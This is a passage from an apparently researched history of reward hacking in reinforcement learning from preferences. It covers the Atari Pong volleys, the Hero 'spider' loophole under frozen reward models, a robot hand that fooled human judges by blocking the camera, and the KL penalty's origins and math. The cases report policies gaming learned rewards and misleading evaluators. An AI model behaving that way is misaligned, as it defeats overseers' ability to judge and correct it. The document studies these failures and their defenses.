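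The volleys are good evidence of a faulty reward, but weaker evidence of overoptimization, which requires the true reward to fall. Pong gives +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, so an endless rally earns 0, which is far less than a good player earns but more than an untrained player who loses almost every point. The learning curves in Christiano and colleagues' paper plot only the true reward, so they do not show whether the learned reward kept rising as the true reward declined. One of the paper's three conference reviewers asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The other two regarded the work mainly as an extension of earlier preference learning, and none discussed refitting or the ensemble as protection against exploitation.

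It is also unclear why later labels helped. The versions with and without online queries had about the same number of labels, so the difference came mainly from which behavior the labels covered. Later labels give the reward model examples of good play that it has never seen, which was Daniel and colleagues' reason for refitting in their robot hand work. They also reveal scores that the policy has learned to inflate. Training on Pong without online queries could have failed for lack of either. Separating the two explanations would require freezing a reward model that had already learned from good play, then training a policy on it.

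The small number of runs is another reason for caution. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a 2018 essay, describes an eight-month attempt to rebuild the system. On the simplest task, moving a dot to the center of a square, settings that had seemed fine succeeded in only one of three repeated runs. If a method works a third of the time, three runs will all fail about 30% of the time. Averages over three Atari runs can therefore reveal large differences but not small ones. The Pong result depends less on averages because the policy's odd behavior is visible in the video.

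The runs with human labels also hint that timing matters. Progress on one robotics task was irregular, which Christiano and colleagues blamed on a contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule. They also suggested that uneven labeling might explain why human labels were often less useful than synthetic ones in the Atari games, since it could concentrate labels in a narrow range of situations. These were single runs, and ordinary human error was another possible cause.

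The Pong experiment offers some evidence about why earlier robotics researchers had said so little about exploitation. The researchers who ran it had written about reward hacking, deliberately trained policies without later labels, and recognized the exploitation that resulted. This supports the idea that concern about AI accidents led researchers to look for such failures. But the Atari system also gave the policy much more to exploit and much longer to search. Its reward model took in 28,224 pixel values at a time, compared with a few fingertip forces for the robot hand, and the policy trained for 50 million steps. Researchers with no interest in safety might therefore also have run into endless volleys.

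### Testing averaging and query choice separately

If the "no ensemble" version did worse than the full system, the cause could be either the loss of averaging or the switch from disagreement-based to random queries. Comparing it with the "random queries" version, which also chose queries at random but kept the ensemble, better isolates the effect of averaging. Christiano and colleagues plotted both versions but did not discuss this comparison, and three to five runs per task may be too few to detect a modest difference.

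Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, choosing the pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed most impaired performance. This is possibly because the models disagree most about odd clips, so people spend their time judging rare behavior and leave common behavior poorly covered. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the result, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do in robotics.

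Later results were more favorable to choosing queries by ensemble disagreement. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, Lee and colleagues found over ten runs that this method, or using a single model's uncertainty, worked better than choosing queries at random. This held even when the simulated judge could declare ties and did so more often on the uncertain pairs. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains policies on several objectives at once, also drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept the most uncertain. The gain over random choice was modest, and the amount of behavior each query covered mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had similarly found longer clips more helpful per comparison, though less helpful per frame. All these experiments measured how well a policy performed for a given number of labels. They suggest that using disagreement can reduce the number of labels needed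 on some tasks, but provide little evidence about whether it helps prevent policies from exploiting the reward model.

A small experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of averaging. The researchers chose all comparisons at random and varied only whether the reward came from one model or the average of five. The policy earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms joined by a doorway. After training a policy alongside the reward model, they froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

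Averaging made little difference to the original policies but a large difference to the new ones. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With five models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the outer room had few labels, and a single reward model sometimes scored places there far too high. The five models rarely made the same error in the same place, so averaging reduced these errors.

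This suggests that refitting had masked a weakness that averaging could fix. The original policy did well with either reward while labels kept arriving, and the false peaks became a problem only when a new policy started exploring without further labels. However, the task was tiny, and McKinney and colleagues warned that averaging might not work at a larger scale.

They also found that refitting does not always make a reward model accurate everywhere. In a second experiment, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run from a fixed number of comparisons, and the researchers varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labeling. Longer training between rounds produced better original policies but worse new ones. With the longest training, nearly all the labeled clips showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspected that the reward model therefore gave poor guidance to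 a policy that could not yet run. They did not find a significant effect of this kind in the two-room task.

The cheetah result makes the Atari system's practice of discarding old labels look riskier. A reward model trained only on recent behavior can be accurate enough for the current policy and still mislead a policy that starts out behaving differently. This matters a great deal to someone who plans to reuse the reward model, though it may not matter to someone who wants only the finished policy.

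### A hand in front of the camera

Refitting and averaging both rely on people's answers being correct, at least on average. Lee and colleagues tested a simulated judge that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and two leading algorithms often performed poorly even though they refitted the reward model throughout training. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random mistakes like these, but not mistakes that every judge makes.

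OpenAI described such a case in its 2017 announcement. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people comparing clips into thinking the robot was holding the object.

More labels on the current policy's behavior would not have helped, because judges who saw the trick again would have preferred it again. The reward model was predicting their choices correctly, and it could have passed any test against further choices by the same people. An ensemble would not have helped either, because all its members would have learned from the same mistaken answers. They would have agreed on a high reward, so the system would have been unlikely to select those clips for labeling. Leike and colleagues' point that a person can correct undesired behavior applies only when the person can see what is wrong.

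The robotics benchmarks could hardly have revealed this problem. Their original rewards penalized large forces at the joints, which are invisible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty to bring the true reward closer to what a person could judge. A program generated the synthetic labels directly from the true reward, so a misleading camera angle could not affect them.

OpenAI solved the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

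## What happened when the reward model was frozen in Atari (2018)

After the Pong failure of 2017, it was unclear whether the policy had exploited its reward model or had merely learned from one trained without examples of good play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI came close to settling this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They froze reward models that had learned from successful play and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of nine games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

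### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues mainly wanted to make preference learning succeed in harder games. An agent that starts out acting at random reaches few situations worth comparing, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. They therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player, using three to nine episodes per game. Six of the games had appeared in earlier work, and they added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent makes little progress in these games without demonstrations.

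After the imitation stage, training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with the reward model fixed within each round. After each round, the system drew pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's recent play and a judge compared them. The reward model then trained further on all the comparisons collected so far, whereas the 2017 system discarded old ones. Comparisons were collected in batches, but each round was only 0.2% of the run, so the reward model was updated often enough to keep up with changes in the policy.

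The full schedule had 6,800 labels: 500 before reinforcement learning began and the rest at a decreasing rate afterward. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels per hour, which makes this about nine hours of work. The labeled clips cover less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most experiments, a program produced the labels by comparing the clips' game scores. Some runs also added automatic labels, which ranked clips of the expert above clips of the early policy.

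When labels arrived throughout training, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and played better than humans in Pong and Enduro.

### The ensemble goes

Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model. They thought that choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty would be ideal, but the 2017 method, which relied on disagreement within an ensemble, did no better than choosing clips uniformly at random and slowed the reward model's updates.

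When they dropped the ensemble, they also stopped averaging scores. They did not indicate that they saw averaging as a protection against exploitation, and they did not test it separately. The frozen-model experiment therefore shows how a policy can exploit a single reward model. An average of several might have held up better, as it did in McKinney and colleagues' small two-room task.

### New agents on old reward models

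To examine the quality of the learned rewards, the team froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it. This could have been easier than the original training, since the new agent's reward reflected all 6,800 labels from the first step and never changed.

The table shows the results for each game. The first column of scores comes from runs with online and automatic labels. The second shows scores from the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score, for comparison.

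| Game | Online labels | True score as reward | Effect of freezing the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Much worse than online |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Much worse than online |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Much worse than online |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | No significant gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No significant gain |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No significant gain |
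| Pong | 19 | 11 | No significant gain |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | No significant gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No significant gain |

Freezing the reward model did not significantly improve performance in any game, so Ibarz and colleagues concluded that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself. Freezing seriously hurt performance in the first three games. They reported no such collapse in the other six, though scores in Seaquest had little room to fall.

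The team plotted predicted reward and game score together for the three failures, which Christiano and colleagues had not done for Pong. Predicted reward rose dramatically, so the agents had learned to earn the reward they were trained on, but they did it with behavior that lowered the true score. If the frozen reward model had simply given a beginner poor guidance, as McKinney and colleagues later suspected in their cheetah task, predicted reward would probably have stayed low as well. This is overoptimization, and lack of exposure to good play cannot fully explain it, because the reward models came from the most successful runs.

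The experiment is small, however. The curves show one seed per game, and McKinney and colleagues noted that the test took up only half a page and did not examine what makes such failures more or less likely. The experiment also stopped the labels and replaced the agent at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Labels had corrected the reward model in situations the first agent reached, and a new agent could reach different ones. Training the original agent further on the frozen model would have shown the effect of stopping the labels alone.

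A new agent does not always fail. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on corrected rewards were near-optimal in three simulated environments, but performance declined in one of them when training ran much longer than it had during the corrections.

### The spider in Hero

Jan Leike described one of the loopholes in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In Hero, a player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting, and then turn around so that the shot went the other way. The shot missed, but the reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward. Since the spider survived, the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

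Comparisons make this kind of error easy to learn because each label covers a whole clip, so the reward model only has to get the clip's total right. Suppose one reward model gives a point when a shot hits a spider, and another gives a point when the agent fires from close range. If nearly every close shot in the labeled clips is followed by a hit, the two models produce almost the same totals. Only a clip that starts or stops between the shot and the hit can distinguish them. Once an agent learns to fire and turn away, only the second model gives it a point each time.

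Checking the reward model against the trained agent's play would not have caused much alarm. In Hero, its predictions matched the game score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues said this imprecision over short stretches made reward models hackable in games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain none and end in a tie. As a result, thousands of labels can contain little information about what earns points.

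### How new labels close a loophole

According to Ibarz and colleagues, frozen and online training had different results because a judge giving online labels can mark down a loophole as soon as exploiting it makes up a significant part of the agent's play. In Hero, a clip of the spider trick earns no points, so it loses to any clip that scores. If neither clip scores, the judge declares a tie, which still pulls the inflated reward prediction for the trick down toward that of ordinary play.

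They compared this process to adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs to fool a neural network and then train the network on them with the correct labels. In the Atari system, the policy finds the misleading inputs while maximizing reward, and the judge provides the correct labels.

The correction depended on how often the agent exploited the loophole, because the system picked clips at random. Under the full schedule, the last rounds had only about five comparisons each, or ten clips. If the agent exploited the loophole in 10% of its play, it would appear in about one clip per round. At 1%, it would appear about once in ten rounds, giving the agent a million steps to practice it. Human judges labeled clips only about every 12 rounds, so the delay was even longer with them.

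Online labels did not prevent exploitation from starting. Ibarz and colleagues saw cases in which the game score temporarily dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when they added mistakes to the labels. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and concluded that online feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. "Preventing" is a little strong for this evidence, because a developer who stopped training during one of the drops would have been left with a bad policy.

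### Human judges did worse

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the judge was a program that could read the game score. In the published reviews of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS worried that the program was simply helping the agent recover the game's own reward, which would make the results less relevant to tasks that have no score. The reviewer also pointed out that human labels nearly always did worse than the program's.

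Agents trained on the contractors' labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because of random labeling errors. The contractors got 5% to 10% of labels wrong, which mattered little in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors also rewarded behavior that the game did not. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not reduce the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit.

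These runs also received labels throughout, but refitting the reward model could not remove the problem, just as it could not have helped with the robot hand in front of the camera. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what defines the true reward. If the game score does, the agents found a way to earn learned reward without playing well, and online feedback sustained it. The finding that hacking persisted only with frozen feedback is therefore best read as applying to judges whose labels are right on average.

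### From Atari to a general program

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda from the same year, reprinted a frozen-model curve as its example of an agent gaming a reward model. It matched ten approaches to five problems that would arise as reward modeling was applied to harder tasks. It proposed online feedback for three of them: the amount of feedback needed, the range of situations it covers, and reward hacking.

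The agenda also noted that this remedy is reactive, because a person can mark down a bad outcome only after it has happened. In Atari the result is a few lost games, but a personal assistant can send an email it should not have sent, and a robot can injure someone. Preventing such outcomes requires a reward model that is accurate about situations the agent has never visited. One proposal was to have people judge hypothetical situations. Another was to train agents to search deliberately for weaknesses in the reward model, like those the Atari agents had found by accident, and have a person review the results. The agenda warned that the extra labels might cost more than developers could afford.

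It also gave a technical reason to expect errors on inputs unlike the training data. Many neural networks are built from functions that continue in straight lines far from that data, so their reward estimates can approach plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme. The invented rule of 0.01 points per word fails in the same way.

Uncertainty estimates could show when a person's feedback would be most informative, and could prompt an agent to ask for help or act cautiously in situations unlike the training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* called ensembles "a very strong baseline" for producing these estimates, but did not list uncertainty estimates among the remedies for reward hacking. The omission is odd, because an agent that avoids high but uncertain rewards would have less reason to exploit them. The reason may be that, according to the paper, existing deep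 learning methods could not estimate uncertainty well enough to handle unfamiliar situations reliably. The Atari work also gave little support to the hope, expressed in the paper, that uncertainty estimates would make online feedback practical, since choosing clips by ensemble disagreement had brought no benefit over choosing them at random.

None of the ten approaches penalized the agent for moving away from a pretrained policy. The Atari agents had a partial substitute, because part of their training objective continued to favor the expert's actions in the situations the expert had recorded. Ibarz and colleagues used it to improve play and did not present it as a defense against exploitation. When they phased it out during training, scores rose in Enduro, where the expert was weak, and fell in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent depended on the demonstrations.

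## Penalties for leaving the pretrained model in music and dialogue (2016–2019)

When OpenAI began tuning language models on human comparisons, it took the KL penalty from research on music and dialogue, not from the research on Atari and robotics. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) credits the penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques, one mainly on music and one on dialogue. Jaques had adapted it from control theory, where its purpose was unrelated to faulty rewards.

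### KL control

Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007) considers a system that moves at random between states when left alone. A controller can raise or lower the probability of each possible next state. It incurs a penalty for the system's current state, plus the KL divergence between the altered probabilities and the original ones.

Todorov chose this cost because it makes the problem easier to solve. The best probabilities have an explicit formula, and a change of variables makes the equation for the value of each state linear. On larger grid mazes, his learning method was faster than Q-learning, a standard algorithm.

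Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the idea to whole sequences of states and called such problems "KL control". In the notation of RLHF, the best policy is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output starts with its probability under the reference model, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, later proved that training a language model with a KL penalty pulls it toward exactly this distribution.

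The formula shows that the penalty is much better at blocking overrated outputs that the reference model rarely produces than ones it produces often. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a nonsensical output a score of 5 and everything else 0. If the reference model produces the nonsense once in a million outputs, the best policy with β = 1 produces it about 150 times in a million. With β = 0.25, the best policy produces almost nothing else. If the overrated output instead makes up 5% of the reference model's outputs, its share rises to 89% even with β = 1.

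In control theory, the reference did not have to represent good behavior. For a block-stacking task, Kappen and colleagues used a reference that picked a block at random and moved it to a neighboring position or left it in place. The reference encoded the possible moves, and the cost function defined the goal of building a single tower.

### Melodies tuned on rules of composition

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first posted in 2016) used a neural network as its reference. The network was trained on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its own melodies wandered and got stuck, and 63% of their notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch.

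The researchers wrote a reward based on a composition textbook. It favored staying in key, repeating short motifs and resolving large leaps, and it subtracted 100 points each time a note repeated too often. They then tuned a copy of the network to maximize

average reward / c − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

while a second copy, which never changed, served as π_ref. Multiplying the whole expression by c gives the KL penalty used in RLHF, with c as β. For each note, the KL term adds log π_ref, which rewards notes that are likely in real songs, and subtracts log π, which rewards variety.

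Jaques and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, one of which used only the log π_ref term. All three nearly eliminated excessive repetition, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 6% to about 70% or more. In a test with 192 ratings, listeners significantly preferred each algorithm's melodies to the original network's.

For comparison, the team tuned a network on the rules alone. The average log probability of its notes under the original network fell to −3.65, or about 2.6% per note, which the team equated with choosing at random among the 38 available actions. The other three versions stayed closer to the original over 3 million training steps. The experiment shows that the rules-only network lost what it had learned from the songs, but the team did not include it in the listening test, so they did not measure how much people liked its melodies.

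Staying close to the original network on average did not preserve all of its behavior either. The version whose notes were most likely under the original network played 29% of them out of key, compared with 0.1% for the original. Listeners still preferred it to the original, but liked the other two versions better. The researchers could have kept all the versions closer to the original by raising c, but they chose 0.5 because the music sounded best at that value.

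They gave two main reasons for the KL term: hand-written rewards are often incomplete and "cannot be fully trusted", and earlier methods that started from a pretrained network let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned. They also wanted varied outputs. They combined the songs and the rules because neither was a perfect standard.

### Molecules made of carbon

*Sequence Tutor* also tested the method on a harder task, writing molecules as strings of characters. The reward favored valid strings and molecules that scored well on several estimates of how useful a drug would be and how easy it would be to make. Jaques and colleagues found that the model could exploit this reward by repeatedly writing a lone nitrogen atom or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

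Even with these patches and the KL term, the tuned model favored simple, carbon-rich molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, as did the scores for solubility in fat and ease of synthesis. But a broader score for drug-likeness, which was also part of the reward, fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The researchers explained that simple strings easily score well on several of the rewards and that carbon is very common in the training data. The KL penalty for using more carbon was therefore small, as it is in the example where the overrated output already makes up 5% of the total.

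Jaques later explained the method on the podcast TalkRL, using molecules as an example. She said that a model trained only on data does not produce optimized molecules, and that one trained only to make molecules easy to synthesize would produce useless chains of carbon.

### Readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) faced a similar problem at the software company Salesforce. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, they trained a network to summarize news articles, with a reward based on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They warned that a model could raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries.

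Their remedy was to keep training on the human-written summaries during reinforcement learning. The mixed loss was

γ × reinforcement learning loss + (1 − γ) × likelihood loss

where the likelihood loss is low when the model gives high probability to the human-written summary. They set γ to 0.9984, partly to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. Google researchers had used a similar mixture for machine translation in 2016.

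Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on scales from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-L, the reward in these runs, is based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Training on the reward alone gave the highest scores and the least readable summaries. One summary of a motor-racing story broke into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." but scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the likelihood-only model's summary. The mixed loss kept part of the gain in ROUGE without making the summaries less readable.

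This is clear evidence of exploitation from the same year as the Pong experiment, and it includes the human ratings of true quality that the Pong experiment lacked. But it compares finished models, so it does not show when quality began to fall during training. The reward was also a fixed formula, so the model exploited the limits of word matching rather than the errors of a reward model.

The likelihood loss and the KL penalty both preserve earlier learning, but the likelihood loss mainly discourages forgetting good outputs, while the KL penalty discourages outputs the reference model would almost never produce. Suppose a model starts producing one particular piece of gibberish half the time and otherwise writes as before. Every good summary is now half as likely, so the likelihood loss rises by only log 2, or 0.7 nats per summary. The KL penalty also depends on how unlikely the gibberish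 was. If the reference model gave it a probability of e^−100, the KL divergence is about 49 nats.

### Dialogue without new conversations

The second paper that Ziegler and colleagues credited, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), applied the KL penalty to learning from human feedback. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies from conversations with more than 40 models, aiming to learn from people's reactions without asking them to label anything. The reward combined signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, long replies and the number of times a user typed "ha", with points for staying on topic and asking questions. They did not train a reward model on human comparisons.

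Training was offline, so the chatbot could not try new replies on people as it learned. This is a problem for Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each possible next word and learns from the highest estimate. If all 20,000 words in the vocabulary were equally good and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest would be about 4 standard deviations too high on average. A chatbot in live conversation would try the overrated word and correct its estimate from the response, which an offline one can't do. Swaminathan and Joachims had faced much the same difficulty with search and advertising logs.

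The KL term kept the chatbot close to a pretrained dialogue model, and so close to language that the data were likely to cover. Jaques and colleagues also wanted the term to keep the chatbot's language realistic, because the true reward for a good conversation is unknown and maximizing a substitute can make conversations worse.

The reward gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. Without the KL term, the chatbot learned to ask a question every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and to use all 30 tokens allowed. Crowdworkers chatted with each bot and rated it on five seven-point scales. The total averaged 11.9 for the version without the KL term and between 14.0 and 14.7 for the three versions with it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, although the individual averages had margins of error of nearly 2 points.

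Two other forms of caution did not help. One ran the network that estimates future reward five times with different parts randomly switched off and used the lowest estimate, which is similar to taking the minimum over an ensemble but takes less computation. Adding this to the version without the KL term left the total at 11.1. The other drew candidate words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest estimated reward. It had the lowest total, 10.6. Jaques and colleagues explained that the reward estimates had become unrealistic, so the method picked bad words even though the candidates came from a sensible model.

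The KL-tuned chatbots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but according to a footnote in the paper, people did not rate their quality higher, which greatly weakens the case for them. The KL term prevented most of the damage from optimizing a poor reward, but leaving the pretrained model untuned would also have avoided that damage. The researchers thought the ratings were no higher because the reward covered only part of what makes a good conversation.

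Even with the KL term, a chatbot trained on the question reward alone easily exploited that reward, though in fluent language. Jaques recalled on TalkRL that the policy could still become repetitive and overly cheerful, and joked that it was "the most Canadian dialogue agent" one could train. Polite phrases are common in ordinary conversation, so using them more often adds little KL divergence.

### A fixed anchor and a limit on each update

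Several reinforcement learning methods already limited how much a policy could change, but most measured the change from the latest policy. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) limited the KL divergence between the behavior in the data already collected and that of the next policy. Without such a limit, a robot could stop exploring after a few lucky results and settle on a poor strategy. They tested the method on tasks that included choosing strokes in simulated robot table tennis.

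*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues used for their robotics tasks. Its KL limit on each update lets training take larger steps without becoming unstable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a 2017 variant of TRPO. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), PPO replaces the strict limit with either a penalty or a cap beyond which changing an action's probability no longer improves the training objective.

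As with the robot hand, the reference moves with every update, so small changes can add up. Applying the KL-control formula repeatedly with β = 1, each time using the latest policy as the reference, raises the probability of the output that scores 5 from one in a million to 0.015% after the first round, 2% after the second, 77% after the third and 99.8% after the fourth. With a fixed reference, the probability stays at 0.015% however long training continues.

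*Sequence Tutor* drew the same distinction by contrasting its fixed reference with the previous policy used in earlier methods. The two kinds of limit can be used together, as when Ziegler and colleagues combined PPO with a penalty for leaving the pretrained model.

Penalizing a policy for moving away from a fixed starting model is useful only if that model's behavior is worth keeping. A network trained on songs or conversations already produces mostly plausible outputs, unlike the untrained Atari policies of 2017.

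### Little debt to AI safety

These papers justify the KL penalty without relying on concern about AI accidents. Todorov wanted problems that a computer could solve quickly, and Peters and colleagues wanted robots to learn without settling too early on a poor strategy. *Sequence Tutor* aimed to generate better melodies and molecules, and suggested reducing bias in machine learning models as a future use.

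The dialogue paper comes closest to a safety motive. It opens with "safety-critical, real-world domains" and argues that developers should test a chatbot before releasing it, so that it doesn't learn inappropriate behavior from users. But that is an argument for learning offline, and the paper justifies the KL term by pointing to overestimated rewards and unrealistic language. It cites Christiano and colleagues only as an example of explicit feedback that would not scale.

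These cases suggest that the KL penalty more likely arose from practical need than from concern about safety. When researchers trained flexible networks on crude rewards, the networks exploited those rewards, and the researchers built defenses because the outputs were visibly bad. The problem was easier to notice than it would be with a learned reward model, however, since anyone can see why a formula that rewards question marks produces too many questions.

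Safety research had more influence on how the penalty developed next. Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he considered language models the most important domain for studying RLHF and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. An early prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, but a larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving took up the work in 2018.

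## The KL penalty in OpenAI's first language experiments (2019)

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published results from training GPT-2, OpenAI's model for predicting web text, on people's comparisons of its writing. Their system combined the KL penalty from music and dialogue research with online refitting of the reward model, which Christiano and colleagues had used in Atari games. In OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the team wrote that it wanted to move safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans".

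The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either CNN and Daily Mail news articles or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

### The penalized reward

For each prompt, a labeler picked the best of four outputs. Reading the prompt takes time, so it is efficient to have the same person judge several outputs. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a score. It learned from a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

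P(A chosen) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the pretrained model's own outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 4 is therefore four standard deviations above that model's average. They then trained the policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the output and π_ref is the pretrained model, which they write as ρ. With β = 0.1, an output that training has made 22,000 times as likely loses 1 point. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the subtracted term equals β times the KL divergence.

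The team gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied outputs and keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Keeping the policy where the reward model is valid directly guards against exploitation. Daniel and colleagues had given the same reason for limiting each update to their robot hand's policy. Jaques and colleagues had mainly distrusted handwritten rewards, whereas OpenAI's reward came from human comparisons.

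The team also tried having the policy and the reward model share one network, partly hoping that the reward model would stay strong enough to resist exploitation. They could not make this work. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million training episodes for the policy, and repeating the labels often enough to keep up with the policy's training led to overfitting.

### Gibberish with a nearly perfect score

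Ziegler and colleagues studied training without labelers by using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued quite different passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average reward was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

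The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without referring to the pretrained model. The outputs then varied more, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", but were still gibberish and scored just as high. The KL penalty also rewards variety, but variety alone did not make the text readable, so the penalty's reference to the pretrained model must have done so.

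A rough calculation shows how strong this protection is. The chance of drawing any particular string of 24 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 is about e^−260. If a piece of gibberish were about that unlikely under the pretrained model, a policy that always produced it would lose 26 points to the KL penalty at β = 0.1 while gaining a score of 8.

The classifier was trained on product reviews rather than on comparisons of the policy's outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can exploit a learned score, but not how quickly the same policy would have exploited a reward model trained on human preferences.

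### A controller for β

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, β rises by 2%, the maximum for one adjustment. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 adjustments. The targets were 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 nats for the descriptive task.

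In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert traces the idea to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. He reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β. Many training recipes for reasoning models, whose rewards come from automatic checks instead of a reward model, have no KL term.

As in the example of the overvalued apologies, a KL target limits how much the policy changes overall, but not which outputs become more likely. With the sentiment target of 10 nats, the policy could learn to always produce a bad output that the pretrained model produces once in 22,000 attempts.

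### Deriving the best policy

The best policy for this reward is the one that Kappen and colleagues had found in control theory. To derive it, fix a prompt and let Z be the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the pretrained model's outputs. Then define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this expression for r in the penalized reward cancels π_ref. The average reward of any policy π is then

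β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its average penalized reward is β log Z.

The argument requires Z to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it always is when there are finitely many possible outputs or the reward has an upper limit. GPT-2's summaries had at most 75 tokens, so the number of possible outputs was finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers heavy-tailed reward errors, for which a KL penalty does not prevent exploitation.

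### Where a bad output takes over

To compare two outputs under the best policy, one can ignore Z, because it cancels:

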